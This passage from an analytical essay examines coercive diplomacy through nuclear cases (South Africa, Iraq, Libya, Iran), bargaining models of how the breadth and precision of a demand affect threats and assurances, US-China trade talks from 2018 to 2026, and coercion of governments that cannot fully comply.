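From 1975 the United States pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and open all its nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. During the 1977 crisis over the Kalahari test site, the American secretary of state offered to show South Africa photographs of the site. President Carter wrote on a memo that the South Africans could save face by lying about their plans, as long as there was no test. South Africa called off the test but kept working on the bomb.

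South Africa's leaders doubted that signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bring relief, because many of the same governments were also punishing them for apartheid. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled thinking that if punishment was coming anyway, "I at least want to be guilty". In September 1985, with sanctions hurting the economy, a cabinet committee reviewed the nuclear programme and confirmed the plan for seven weapons. President Reagan had tried to treat the nuclear issue separately, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto of a law that combined nuclear and anti-apartheid sanctions. An American envoy told the foreign minister that wider relief would depend on political reform.

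South Africa gave way on both apartheid and nuclear weapons under F. W. de Klerk. It completed its accession to the NPT on 10 July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 sanctions the same day. Pauly does not claim this as a success for assurance, because he thinks the government dismantled its weapons mainly because it did not want a Black-majority government to inherit them. The earlier failure fits his theory better, but the United States could have offered relief for signing the treaty only by giving up some of its pressure against apartheid, which Congress had good reason to keep.

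After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and linked sanctions relief to cooperation with inspectors. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons that year, along with many of the records, and tried to admit only what it thought the inspectors already knew. Its foreign minister feared that a fuller confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. Without the records, Iraq could not later prove that it had disarmed.

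In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew the weapons programmes well, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials assumed he would reveal everything, so they moved boxes of documents to his chicken farm and tipped off the inspectors. At the time, this convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at deception, which was roughly the reaction Saddam had feared. The CIA later concluded that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean.

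In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with the inspectors, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December.

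The evidence from Iraq is unusually good because Saddam recorded his meetings and American forces captured the tapes. It is clearest for the mid-1990s, because from 1998 the United States openly wanted to remove him, and few rulers would agree to that whatever they were promised. The theory also fails for November 2002, when Saddam let inspectors back in although, in Pauly's judgement, nothing he did could have prevented an invasion.

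### Libya and Iran

Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie and to give up its unconventional weapons. In 1998 they separated the demands. UN sanctions would end if Libya surrendered the suspects, while American sanctions would remain until it dealt with the weapons. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999 and the UN suspended its sanctions. But Libya's nuclear programme continued, and around the end of 2001 it paid the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a uranium-enrichment plant.

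Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, suspected a trap. The British and American negotiators kept the talks from Israel and from hardliners in Washington, including John Bolton at the State Department. In October the two countries' intelligence services removed centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, then told the Libyans privately. Libya admitted inspectors within two weeks but went on hiding much of the nuclear work. In November the negotiators presented a recording of Khan talking to the head of the programme, and in December Libya showed inspectors its warhead designs.

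On 13 December American troops captured Saddam, and Qaddafi hesitated again. Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned him and promised a positive response if he gave up the weapons. Libya announced two days later that it would give them up.

Pauly uses this timing to challenge the popular view that the Iraq war frightened Libya into disarming. The danger to Qaddafi rose sharply in March and again in December, and both times he wanted reassurance before he would go further. The evidence on shared intelligence is harder to interpret. Seeing the centrifuge parts may have convinced Qaddafi that it was safe to confess, but it also showed him that he could no longer hide. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, hoped it would increase Libya's incentive to disarm, which sounds more like pressure than reassurance. But Qaddafi's son said the discreet handling of the seizure had reassured his father. Pauly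 admits there is little direct evidence of how Tripoli understood most of these signals.

The United States soon lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006. In 2011, during Libya's civil war, the United States and its allies helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. According to participants' memoirs, the 2003 bargain hardly came up in the White House discussions.

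Iran is an awkward case for the theory, but also one of its better ones. In 2003, with American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, Iran suspended uranium enrichment and halted its organised effort to build a bomb, although the United States had offered no assurance. Pauly accepts that fear explains this better than his theory does, but notes that Iran quietly continued some of the research. Talks with Britain, France and Germany then failed in 2005. The United States, which Iran feared most, had not taken part. When it joined a new offer in 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said "security assurances are not on the table".

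By 2015 the pressure was much greater. Iran's economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, and its crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013. The negotiators also paid far more attention to relief. The Obama administration confined its demands to the nuclear programme and left missiles and foreign policy aside. This was difficult because officials had used the same sanctions for several purposes. The sanctions on Iran's central bank, for instance, were officially about money laundering, although an American official later said "of course" they were about the nuclear issue. The two sides kept the money-laundering label but unfroze the bank's foreign assets and reconnected it to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. Their agreement also prohibited the United States from reimposing the same sanctions under another name.

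The other two remedies also played a part, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Legislation limited Congress's power over sanctions relief, and Israel decided for the time being not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA and Western governments already knew much about Iran's past weapons work, so Iran had less to fear from inspection. In July 2015 Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and send nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. It did so even though its supreme leader had said throughout that the Americans were untrustworthy, so the assurance evidently did not have to be perfect.

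In 2013 Iranians also elected a president who had promised to seek sanctions relief, and the United States offered to let Iran keep a small enrichment programme. That offer reduced what Iran had to give up, which would make a deal more likely even if Iran trusted the Americans no more than before. But Iran had rejected the 2006 offer, which included a similar concession, so the concession was probably not enough by itself.

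In 2018 the Trump administration withdrew from the nuclear agreement and restored sanctions to force Iran to make further concessions. The threat was credible and the economic damage severe, but Iran refused. Pauly attributes the refusal to Iran's lack of assurance that it would avoid punishment if it complied. The United States had just shown that compliance would not protect it.

### Whether four cases are enough

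Pauly divides the four cases into 26 periods and rates how believable the target found the threats and the assurances in each. He left assurance unrated in two early periods when threats were weak and the target defied them. The other 24 fall out as follows:

| Pauly's rating of assurance | Periods with a concession | Periods of defiance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 7 | 0 |
| Low | 2 | 15 |

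Pauly rated the threat as highly credible in 13 of the 15 periods of defiance, which is strong evidence against the idea that a believable threat is enough to secure compliance. The pattern looks almost too neat, perhaps partly because he knew what each target had done when he judged what it had believed. He relied on officials' statements where he could, but many of these are recollections from people with reputations to protect. For Iran, he depended heavily on interviews with Americans and Israelis. There are also other explanations for what happened in several periods, including South Africa's disarmament and Libya's defiance before 1998, when the United States wanted Qaddafi gone.

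The theory is also hard to disprove. Pauly says some assurance is always necessary, but a target facing a severe threat will accept less. He can therefore explain a concession made with little assurance, as in Iran in 2003, by the severity of the threat. In a fairer test, researchers would rate the assurances without knowing the outcome, and would include cases where the target refused despite strong assurance, which are missing from his four.

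Pauly chose these cases from 21 attempts to stop a country's nuclear programme by threats, partly because they left good records. He counts 15 of the 21, or 71 percent, as successes. That is a much higher rate than most studies of coercion report, partly because he accepts any nuclear concession as a success. He argues that nuclear programmes are a hard test, because the targets care so much about their security and the coercers are so much stronger. It is reasonable to expect the first two remedies to carry over to other demands, since most governments that make demands have other quarrels with the target and allies with their own aims. The third seems less likely to carry over, because showing a target what you know helps when it is hiding something, but would make little difference to a government asked to stop selling machines that it exports openly.

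Outside the nuclear field, the closest case to a modern technology cut-off may be the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* discusses briefly. The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil. When Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions that August, President Roosevelt responded with two further conditions, and in November he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and went to war. This fits the theory that compliance must bring relief, but they may also have thought that Roosevelt was asking for too much.

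## How the breadth of a demand affects its force

As Roosevelt added conditions in 1941, giving in meant conceding more, and relief looked less likely. The word "broad" doesn't distinguish these two effects, partly because people use it to mean four different things.

### Four kinds of breadth

In the earlier example, a government threatens to stop chip deliveries unless another country admits inspectors to a data centre. That government could broaden its demand in four ways. It could ask to inspect 40 data centres instead of one. It could add parts, such as a ban on certain chip designs and the release of a detained engineer. It could vaguely tell the target to "stop dangerous AI development". Or it could demand a change of institutions, such as an independent regulator with the power to shut data centres down.

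A larger demand requires the target to give up more but does not by itself change the coercer's leverage, so the target may refuse it while believing the threat just as much.

Adding parts to a demand increases what the target must give up to comply. If one punishment covers all the parts, the target may also doubt that partial compliance would bring any relief. But the two sides can trade items on a long list, because they seldom rank them in the same order.

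A vague demand weakens both the threat and the assurance, because the coercer can treat a small gesture as compliance to avoid an expensive punishment, or can always find something still missing after the target complies. Suppose a precise demand makes a cut-off that would cost the target $6 billion 80 percent likely after refusal and 20 percent likely after compliance, which gives the coercer $3.6 billion of leverage. If vagueness changes those probabilities to 60 and 40 percent, its leverage falls to $1.2 billion.

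A demand for institutional change mainly affects the target's willingness to comply. A new regulator takes years to build, so nobody can verify compliance by a 30-day deadline, and the target cannot easily undo the change if the coercer breaks its word. Coercers also ask for institutional change because it is hard to reverse. A government can restart a subsidy a month after stopping it, but it can less easily repeal a law and close the agency that enforces it.

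### How asking for more can signal resolve

*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) argues that a large demand can make a threat more believable, even when the coercer delivers it privately and delivering it requires no sacrifice. By asking for a lot, the coercer gives up a smaller settlement that it could have had more easily and that a bluffer would usually prefer.

In his model, the coercer asks for a moderate or a large concession, the target grants a small, moderate or large one, and the coercer then decides whether to fight. Neither knows how willing the other is to fight. Suppose the three concessions are worth 25, 50 and 75 to the coercer. The target has a 20 percent chance of granting the large concession if the coercer asks for it, and a 60 percent chance of granting the moderate one if the coercer asks for that instead. Otherwise the target grants only the small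 one.

A bluffing coercer, which will accept whatever it gets, can expect 40 from the moderate demand and 35 from the large one, so it makes the moderate demand. Only a coercer that would rather fight than settle for the moderate concession gains by making the large demand. A target that receives the large demand can therefore be sure that the threat is real. But if the target had a 40 percent chance of granting the large concession, the large demand would be worth 45 to the bluffer. Every coercer would then make the large demand, and the target could not infer from it whether the threat was real.

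The signal works only under two conditions. The moderate settlement must leave the coercer better off than fighting, because otherwise the coercer loses nothing by demanding the maximum. The target must also be more likely to refuse a larger demand, even when it believes the threat. Trager thinks both conditions are common, since governments often have only a few practical settlements to choose from, or have to carry out a settlement together. He does not discuss vague demands, but on his account they should be poor signals, because the target cannot tell which smaller settlement the coercer has given up.

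Trager's main example is the crisis of 1859. Piedmont was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that it disarm. Austria refused a compromise in which it would have pulled its own troops back from the border in return, and Lord Loftus, the British ambassador in Vienna, reported that he had "not the smallest hope" it would agree. In Trager's reading, Loftus concluded that Austria was ready to fight for its full demand because it had turned down terms Piedmont was much more likely to accept.

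Loftus was right about Austria, but the demand failed. Piedmont's prime minister, Camillo Cavour, wanted war, and France had secretly promised to join him if Austria appeared to be the aggressor. Only days before the Austrian ultimatum arrived on 23 April, France and Britain had pressed Cavour into reluctantly agreeing to disarm. The ultimatum allowed him three days to comply, but it also gave him a reason to back out of that agreement. Piedmont refused, Austria invaded, and by July Austria had lost Lombardy.

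The same thing happened in February 1991, when the United States told Iraq to leave Kuwait City within two days and the rest of Kuwait within seven. Iraq had already offered to leave the city in four days and the rest of the country in 21. The faster timetable would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon equipment, and weakening that army had become an American aim. By rejecting Iraq's offer, the United States gave good evidence that it would fight over the timetable. Iraq did not accept the timetable, and the ground war began.

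In both crises the larger demand made the threat more believable and compliance less likely, as Trager's second condition implies. His historical evidence, largely from British diplomatic reports, shows that diplomats drew such conclusions from what other governments asked for, but not how often they were right. Diplomats also drew the opposite conclusion from concessions. When France offered Prussia terms in 1870, the British ambassador decided that France would "yield almost anything" except territory.

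### Why stronger coercers may fail more often

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* assumes that the coercer's willingness to fight is already known, so a larger demand has no value as a signal. But the coercer does not know how much the target will tolerate. If it demands more, it gains more if the target accepts, but the target is more likely to refuse.

Suppose the target holds something worth 100, and the coercer has a 60 percent chance of winning it in a war. Whoever wins, the coercer would lose 15 from the fighting itself, a tough target 5, and a weak target 25. A tough target will therefore give up as much as 65 to avoid war, and a weak target as much as 85. The coercer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the target is tough. If it demands 65, it will certainly succeed. If it demands 85, it has a 40 percent chance of getting 85 and a 60 percent chance of a war worth 45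 to it, for an average of 61. It therefore makes the smaller demand.

Now suppose the coercer becomes stronger, and its losses from war would be only 5. The average value of demanding 85 rises to 67, so the coercer risks making that demand. It does better on average, but its success rate falls from 100 to 40 percent. This could explain why militarily stronger states in Sechser's dataset succeeded less often than weaker ones.

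By the same reasoning, he expects coercion to succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers ask them for less. Comparing success rates alone therefore can't show the effect of a demand's size, because coercers base their demands on what they think the target will accept.

A weak target is harder to coerce when it expects further demands, because refusing now may make it look tough later. If both sides expect a second dispute and value it today at half as much as the first, the weak target in the example will refuse any demand above 75, rather than only those above 85.

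In 1939 Stalin demanded a naval base at Hanko, a new border near Leningrad and several islands from Finland. Soviet negotiators tried to discover the Finns' limit by pointing at a map and asking about one island after another, but the Finns refused to cooperate. Stalin expected them to back down and barely reduced his demands. He went to war on 30 November and lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers, though Finland eventually ceded more land than he had asked for. The Soviet demands were large and had many parts, but they were specific enough that everyone knew which islands Stalin wanted.

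The evidence that strong states make larger demands is mixed, because the nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study demanded territory or a change of government less often than other states. But the type of demand is only a rough guide to its size.

### Demands that threaten survival

A target may resist much more strongly when a demand endangers the people who have to accept it. *On Death Ground* (Haun, 2010) studied 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. Coercion succeeded in just over half of them. Haun argues that weak states usually resist, if they have the means, when conceding would threaten the survival of the state, its regime or its leader. Great powers create this problem themselves, because their military advantage allows them to make large demands and tempts them to ask for too much.

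Even a minor concession can threaten a leader, because domestic rivals may take it as a sign of weakness and plot a revolt. The risk of complying therefore depends partly on who sees it. A ruler might quietly cancel a research contract but refuse to cancel it after a televised ultimatum.

Haun gives less weight than Pauly to the target's fear that the coercer will punish it even if it complies, or will make further demands. He thinks great powers have largely overcome this problem by forming coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, and exchanging concessions step by step. He also points out that some demands are meant to fail. In his account, the Bush administration adopted a demand in late 1990 that it expected Saddam Hussein to refuse, so that his refusal would justify a war.

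A coercer may want its demand to be refused, which complicates Trager's explanation of the 1991 timetable. Such a coercer will also pass up easier settlements, and the target will correctly conclude that the coercer is willing to fight. But the target has no reason to give way if it thinks the coercer will find another reason to attack.

### Whether it matters that an offer is final

In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) find that for any outcome a long negotiation could produce in their model, there is a take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same risk of war and the same division of benefits. This contradicts the common view that an ultimatum is the riskiest way to make a demand, because it leaves no room for bargaining.

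In the model, the target knows its own strength but the coercer does not. If long talks gave strong targets better terms than weak ones, weak targets would act like strong ones until they got the better terms too. All targets that settle must therefore get the same terms, and targets too strong to accept those terms fight. A single final offer of the same terms would have had the same result.

Fey and Kenkel found that historical crises with an ultimatum were slightly less likely to end in war, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that a coercer should worry more about what it asks for than about whether it calls the offer final.

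The result depends on assumptions that technology disputes may not meet. The model gives private information to only one side, so it excludes the situation Trager studied, in which the target is unsure whether the coercer is bluffing. It also assumes that the two sides divide a single prize and that nothing they do while bargaining changes how much a conflict would hurt them. But a government facing a chip cut-off can use six months of talks to stockpile chips or find another supplier. In that case, a short deadline could give the coercer more leverage than a long negotiation on the same terms.

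### American demands on China, 2018 to 2020

Made in China 2025 was a 2015 plan to use heavy state support to make China a leader in ten industries, including semiconductors, robots and aircraft. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reported that China was pressing foreign companies to hand over technology and stealing trade secrets by hacking, and used these findings to justify tariffs. That May, American negotiators took a written list of demands to Beijing.

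The list was broad in all four senses. It called for a $200 billion cut in China's trade surplus with the United States by 2020 and covered subjects from farm goods to hacking. It also called for China to stop "market-distorting subsidies" that could contribute to excess capacity in the Made in China 2025 industries. Nobody had agreed which subsidies those were, and ending them would have changed how the Chinese state directed its economy.

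China could not reasonably think that the tariff threat was a bluff, because the United States carried it out. By September 2019 American tariffs covered more than $350 billion of Chinese goods a year. In December 2018 the two presidents had agreed to negotiate on "structural changes", and by spring the two sides had a long draft. Reuters reported in May 2019 that China had deleted from the draft its commitments to change its laws.

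The two governments signed a narrower agreement, known as Phase One, on 15 January 2020. Its text shows which of the original demands survived.

| American demand, May 2018 | Agreement of January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Cut the trade surplus by $200 billion | China would buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels |
| End subsidies that feed excess capacity in Made in China 2025 industries | No limit on these subsidies |
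| End forced technology transfer | Neither side would require or pressure companies to transfer technology |
| End state-backed hacking of companies | Trade-secret rules would cover electronic intrusion, with no separate commitment on state hacking |
| Cut most tariffs to American levels | No general cut |

China did accept some institutional changes. It promised to remove limits on foreign ownership of securities and life insurance firms by 1 April 2020, and to strengthen its rules on trade secrets and patents. These changes came with dates or specific legal wording, and Chinese officials had already planned some of them. Negotiators deferred the issue of subsidies to a second phase of talks, which never produced an agreement.

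Precise targets made China's compliance measurable but did not guarantee it. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought only 58 percent of the American exports it had committed to buy in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic disrupted trade in both years, so the shortfall is not clear evidence of bad faith.

The United States also offered little relief. It halved a 15 percent tariff on about $120 billion of goods and cancelled a planned increase, but kept its 25 percent tariff on another $250 billion. China therefore still faced most of the tariffs if it signed a modest agreement, and would have faced somewhat more if it refused. This gave it little reason to dismantle its industrial policy, however believable the threat was.

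### Rare earths and export rules in autumn 2025

The 2025 dispute was over much more specific measures. On 29 September, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended American export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on certain blacklists (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025).

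Since April, China had restricted exports of some rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. On 9 October it announced much wider controls. According to another law firm's note, Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025), the new controls covered rare earths, lithium battery materials and processing equipment, and applied to transactions outside China. They also included an ownership rule much like the American one. The next day President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November and new controls on software exports.

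Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Afterwards, the White House announced in a single sentence of a fact sheet that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, 2025). China suspended six numbered announcements until 10 November 2026, but its April rare-earth controls stayed in force. Trump's 100 percent tariff never took effect.

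The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule worldwide, including for companies with no connection to China. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) also notes that the rule would return automatically in November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. This resembles the idea of letting chip licences lapse unless a committee renews them, since in both cases punishment would resume if officials did nothing.

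Both governments had asked for something easy to define. Each wanted the other to stop applying a particular rule, and anyone could check an official notice to see whether it had. Neither had to change its institutions, and neither had to trust the other very far, because each could restore its own rule if the other did.

Still, the Affiliates Rule was six weeks old when the United States suspended it, and China's new controls were about a month old. On these measures, the deal largely returned both countries to their September positions. It is good evidence that two governments can cancel recent threats against each other, but weaker evidence that a narrow demand can make a rival abandon something it has long valued.

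### What happened in November 2026

Both governments extended the suspensions for two months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the plan on 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived for a state visit. According to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had been discussing "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He did not promise to finish a bigger deal by the new deadline.

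The official notices followed in early November. In *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that the Commerce Department extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule through 10 January 2027. The USTR similarly extended its suspension of measures against China's shipping industry, as well as 178 exemptions from older tariffs.

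On 9 November China announced its side, which AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) sets out item by item:

- China kept a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended and a 10 percent tariff in place.
- It continued to waive the newer export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies.
- It left restrictions on 27 American companies suspended, though Chinese firms still had to apply for permission to deal with them.
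- It put off special port fees and an investigation into shipping supply chains.

China also warned that it might adjust its tariffs. American courts had struck down some of the tariffs behind the original truce, and Washington planned to replace them under Section 301, the trade law it had used in 2018. The two sides had proposed a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, but had not completed it.

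The truce has not settled the wider dispute. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, reports that China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Its rare-earth shipments remained far below their earlier level. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

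Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned not to fulfil its side of a deal all at once. Holding something back gives China a way to respond if the United States becomes tougher or breaks its own promise, but it also gives American officials a reason to complain that China has not complied. Analysts expected Trump and Xi to discuss another extension at the December meeting of G20 leaders in Miami.

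### Breadth or counter-threats

China's ability to retaliate changed between 2018 and 2025, so the breadth of American demands may not fully explain why the United States failed in 2018 and did better in 2025, when it asked for less. In 2017 China bought only about $130 billion of American goods, while the United States bought about $505 billion of Chinese goods, so China could not match American tariffs dollar for dollar. When Xi visited a rare-earth plant in May 2019, many people took it as a hint that China might cut off supplies, but it did not. In 2025 China imposed controls that could have stopped factories in the United States and allied countries.

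China's counter-threat probably also narrowed the American demands. In Sechser's example, the coercer asks for 85 when it would lose 5 from a conflict, and for only 65 when it would lose 15. By the same logic, a government that expects to lose its supply of magnets has good reason to drop its complaints about industrial policy and concentrate on getting the magnets back. If so, the narrow terms at Busan were partly a result of China's strength and are not a fully separate explanation for the deal.

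The best evidence that breadth matters comes from within the 2018–2020 talks. China's power to retaliate was the same whichever item the negotiators were discussing, yet they agreed on purchase figures and dates for opening financial markets but set no limits on the disputed industrial subsidies. This is what we would expect if vague and institutional demands are harder to satisfy. But China also cared more about its semiconductor industry than about its soybean imports, so the value of the concessions might explain the result just as well.

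Counter-threats explain the events of 2025 and 2026 better than the breadth of the demands does. They explain why the United States and China both retreated quickly and preferred short suspensions to permanent repeal. They also help explain why China has been slow to release rare earths, even though a shipment of rare earths is as specific and easy to verify as one of soybeans.

Another American threat from 2018 shows that a coercer can sometimes obtain institutional change when the target has no counter-threat. In April the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had violated a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts and halted its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and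 accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The case involved more than a government and a firm, because Xi had asked Trump to help the company. But the terms were precise, the ban threatened ZTE's survival, and the United States lifted it in July after the company paid.

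## When a government cannot deliver what is demanded

ZTE could do everything the Commerce Department asked because it had the money and its shareholders could replace the board. Many other targets are less able to comply. A government told to close every unlicensed laboratory on its territory, or to keep an armed group from crossing a border, may try and still fail, because it doesn't control the people who have to change their behaviour.

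A short argument suggests that threatening such a government is pointless:

1. Coercion works only if the target can avoid the harm by its own choice.
2. A target that lacks the capacity to comply cannot avoid the harm by its own choice.
3. Coercion therefore fails against that target.

The first premise is close to Schelling's remark that a threat is supposed to give somebody a choice. The second holds when the target has no capacity, but capacity usually comes in degrees. A government that can arrest half of its smugglers, for example, has some control over what happens to it. Even where the conclusion is true, it concerns only the target's behaviour, and the threat may still be real.

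A government's inability to comply can make punishment more likely. A coercer that wants a war can demand the impossible and use the failure as a pretext. A sincere coercer can mistake inability for refusal, as partly happened with Iraq in the 1990s after it destroyed the records it needed to prove that it had disarmed. But inability can also make punishment less likely, because a coercer that knows the government cannot comply gains little by punishing it, and may weaken the only authority that could one day comply. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues) reports that policymakers commonly believe sanctions can deter states that sponsor terrorists but backfire against states that merely host them.

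A target's inability therefore has no fixed effect on threat credibility. Its effect on leverage is easier to work out.

### How capacity enters the target's decision

The following rule is an illustration, not a published result. Let *p* be the chance of punishment after refusal and *q* the chance after full compliance. Let *s* be the chance that an honest attempt to comply succeeds, *P* the harm the punishment would do, and *c* the burden of trying.

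If the target refuses, its expected loss is *pP*. If it tries, it pays *c* and then faces the lower risk *q* if it succeeds. Suppose the coercer treats a failed attempt like a refusal, so that failure brings the higher risk *p*. The target then does better by trying only if

*c* < *s*(*p* − *q*)*P*.

The right-hand side is the coercer's leverage, as in the earlier examples, but now multiplied by the target's capacity. With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1 and *P* = 100, a fully capable target would bear a cost of up to 70. If trying costs 20, a target with a 90 percent chance of success tries, because it would bear up to 63. A target with a 25 percent chance would bear only up to 17.5, so it refuses, even though the threat is just as credible.

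A coercer can compensate for a target's low capacity by threatening more harm, unless the target has no chance of succeeding. If the coercer doubles the threatened harm to 200, its leverage over the weaker target rises to 35, and the target tries to comply. But three in four attempts fail, and the coercer then usually punishes a government that did its best.

Broader demands make this worse. If a demand has ten parts and the target has an independent 90 percent chance of delivering each one, its chance of delivering all ten is only about 35 percent, which leaves leverage of about 24. With twelve parts, leverage falls just below 20, and a target that loses 20 by trying refuses, even though it could probably deliver any single part. If the coercer would accept nine parts out of ten, the chance of success rises to about 74 percent and leverage to about 52. The independence assumption is too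 pessimistic for many real demands, since one shortage of money or police tends to cause several failures at once. This raises the chance of complete success above 35 percent, but when the target does fail, it fails on more parts on average.

A coercer could also forgive honest failure. If it can recognise a genuine attempt and punishes it only at the lower rate *q*, the target tries whenever *c* < (*p* − *q*)*P*. The target's capacity no longer affects whether it tries, so the coercer has its full leverage of 70 even over a government with almost no chance of success. The coercer still gets its result only when an attempt succeeds, but a target with a 25 percent chance of success that would otherwise not try now delivers one time in four. If the coercer recognises only half of all honest failures, its leverage over that target still rises from 17.5 to about 44.

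### Pretended inability

Forgiving failure tempts a government to fake an attempt. Suppose the coercer can't tell a token effort, which has no chance of success, from a real attempt. The government loses 2 by staging the token effort, and the remaining risk of punishment brings its total loss to 12. A real attempt would bring a total loss of 30, and open refusal 80. The government therefore does best by faking, for example by making a few arrests and claiming that it can't find the laboratories. If the coercer never mistakes an honest failure for a token effort, it must expose a little over a quarter of token efforts to make a real attempt the government's better option.

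Schultz models the underlying difficulty in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (2010). One state controls a policy that benefits it and harms another state, such as arming rebels across the border. The two can agree on a limit, but the first state then repeatedly chooses whether to respect it, and the second sees that choice only imperfectly. If cheating is tempting and hard to detect, the agreement doesn't hold, and the two may fight even though both would prefer an enforceable compromise.

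Schultz compares this with states that backed rebels in other countries' civil wars. Such support is associated with a substantially higher risk of military disputes between the two states, deadlier disputes, and repeated violence. Agreements to limit the support are unlikely to reduce the violence unless they include either monitoring or concessions from the state the rebels are fighting. Monitoring makes cheating easier to catch, and concessions reduce the incentive to cheat. Part of the association probably reflects older quarrels, since governments mostly arm rebels in countries they already dislike, but that would not explain why the terms of an agreement matter.

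His model is about cheating, and the government in it can stop the harmful policy whenever it likes. But cheating and incapacity look the same from across the border. Rebels keep arriving whether the government next door is secretly paying them or has lost control of the province they come from. Bapat and colleagues focus on this uncertainty in their work on sanctions. A coercer often doesn't know whether it faces a sponsor or a mere host, and if it punishes only sponsors, each sponsor has a reason to present itself as a helpless host.

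Some theorists conclude that a coercer must occasionally punish a government for failing, even when the government may have done its best. Wolford and Rider (2024), in *Weak sovereignty and interstate war*, cite a model by Gerard Padró i Miquel and Pierre Yared in which a stronger party can't observe how hard its agent is working and sometimes uses force to keep up the agent's effort. This is a good reason to punish failure only if the government has enough capacity for more effort to make a difference.

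### When subjects can break the agreement

In their own model, Wolford and Rider remove the uncertainty but still assume a weak government. A foreign state bargains with a government whose subjects can violate any agreement the two reach. The subjects might be soldiers, smugglers, militants or firms. The government can deter them with penalties, but it may be unable or unwilling to pay for them.

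The foreign state first proposes how to divide whatever is in dispute. If the government rejects the proposal, the two states fight. If it accepts, it decides how much to spend on enforcement, and its subjects then decide whether to obey. The more the government concedes, the more its subjects gain by violating the agreement. Violations hurt both states.

One of their numerical examples, scaled to a prize of 100, shows how this limits what a strong state should ask for. A war would leave the foreign state with 45 and the government with 30. If the subjects always obeyed, the foreign state could demand 70, and the government would accept the remaining 30 to avoid a war. But subjects who break the agreement gain 40 percent of whatever the government concedes and lose 10. They therefore obey without a threatened penalty only when the concession is 25 or less. Above that, the government has to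 threaten a penalty that covers the difference, and it loses 1 for each unit of penalty.

Violations would do damage of 25, of which the government would suffer 10 and the foreign state 15. The government will therefore spend up to 10 on enforcement, which is enough to make its subjects comply with concessions of up to 50. If the foreign state demands 60, the government agrees but lets its subjects violate the agreement, and the foreign state is left with 45 after the damage. The foreign state therefore demands 50, because the much harsher terms it could have forced the government to sign would have been worth less.

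Changing two of the values produces the model's other outcomes.

| Cost of each unit of penalty | Total damage from violations | Best choice for the foreign state | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Demand 50, which the government will enforce | 50 |
| 2 | 15 | Demand 64 and put up with violations | 55 |
| 2 | 35 | Go to war | 45 |

In the first outcome, which Wolford and Rider call subsidised enforcement, the foreign state helps the government enforce the agreement by demanding less than its own military strength would allow. In the second, the foreign state tolerates violations because they do little damage. In the third, enforcement is burdensome and violations do serious damage, so the best enforceable agreement would give the foreign state 42.5 and the best unenforced one only 35. Both are worse for it than war, so it fights even though nobody in the model is bluffing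 or misinformed. A government with a strong army avoids this problem because it can hold out for terms that its subjects will accept.

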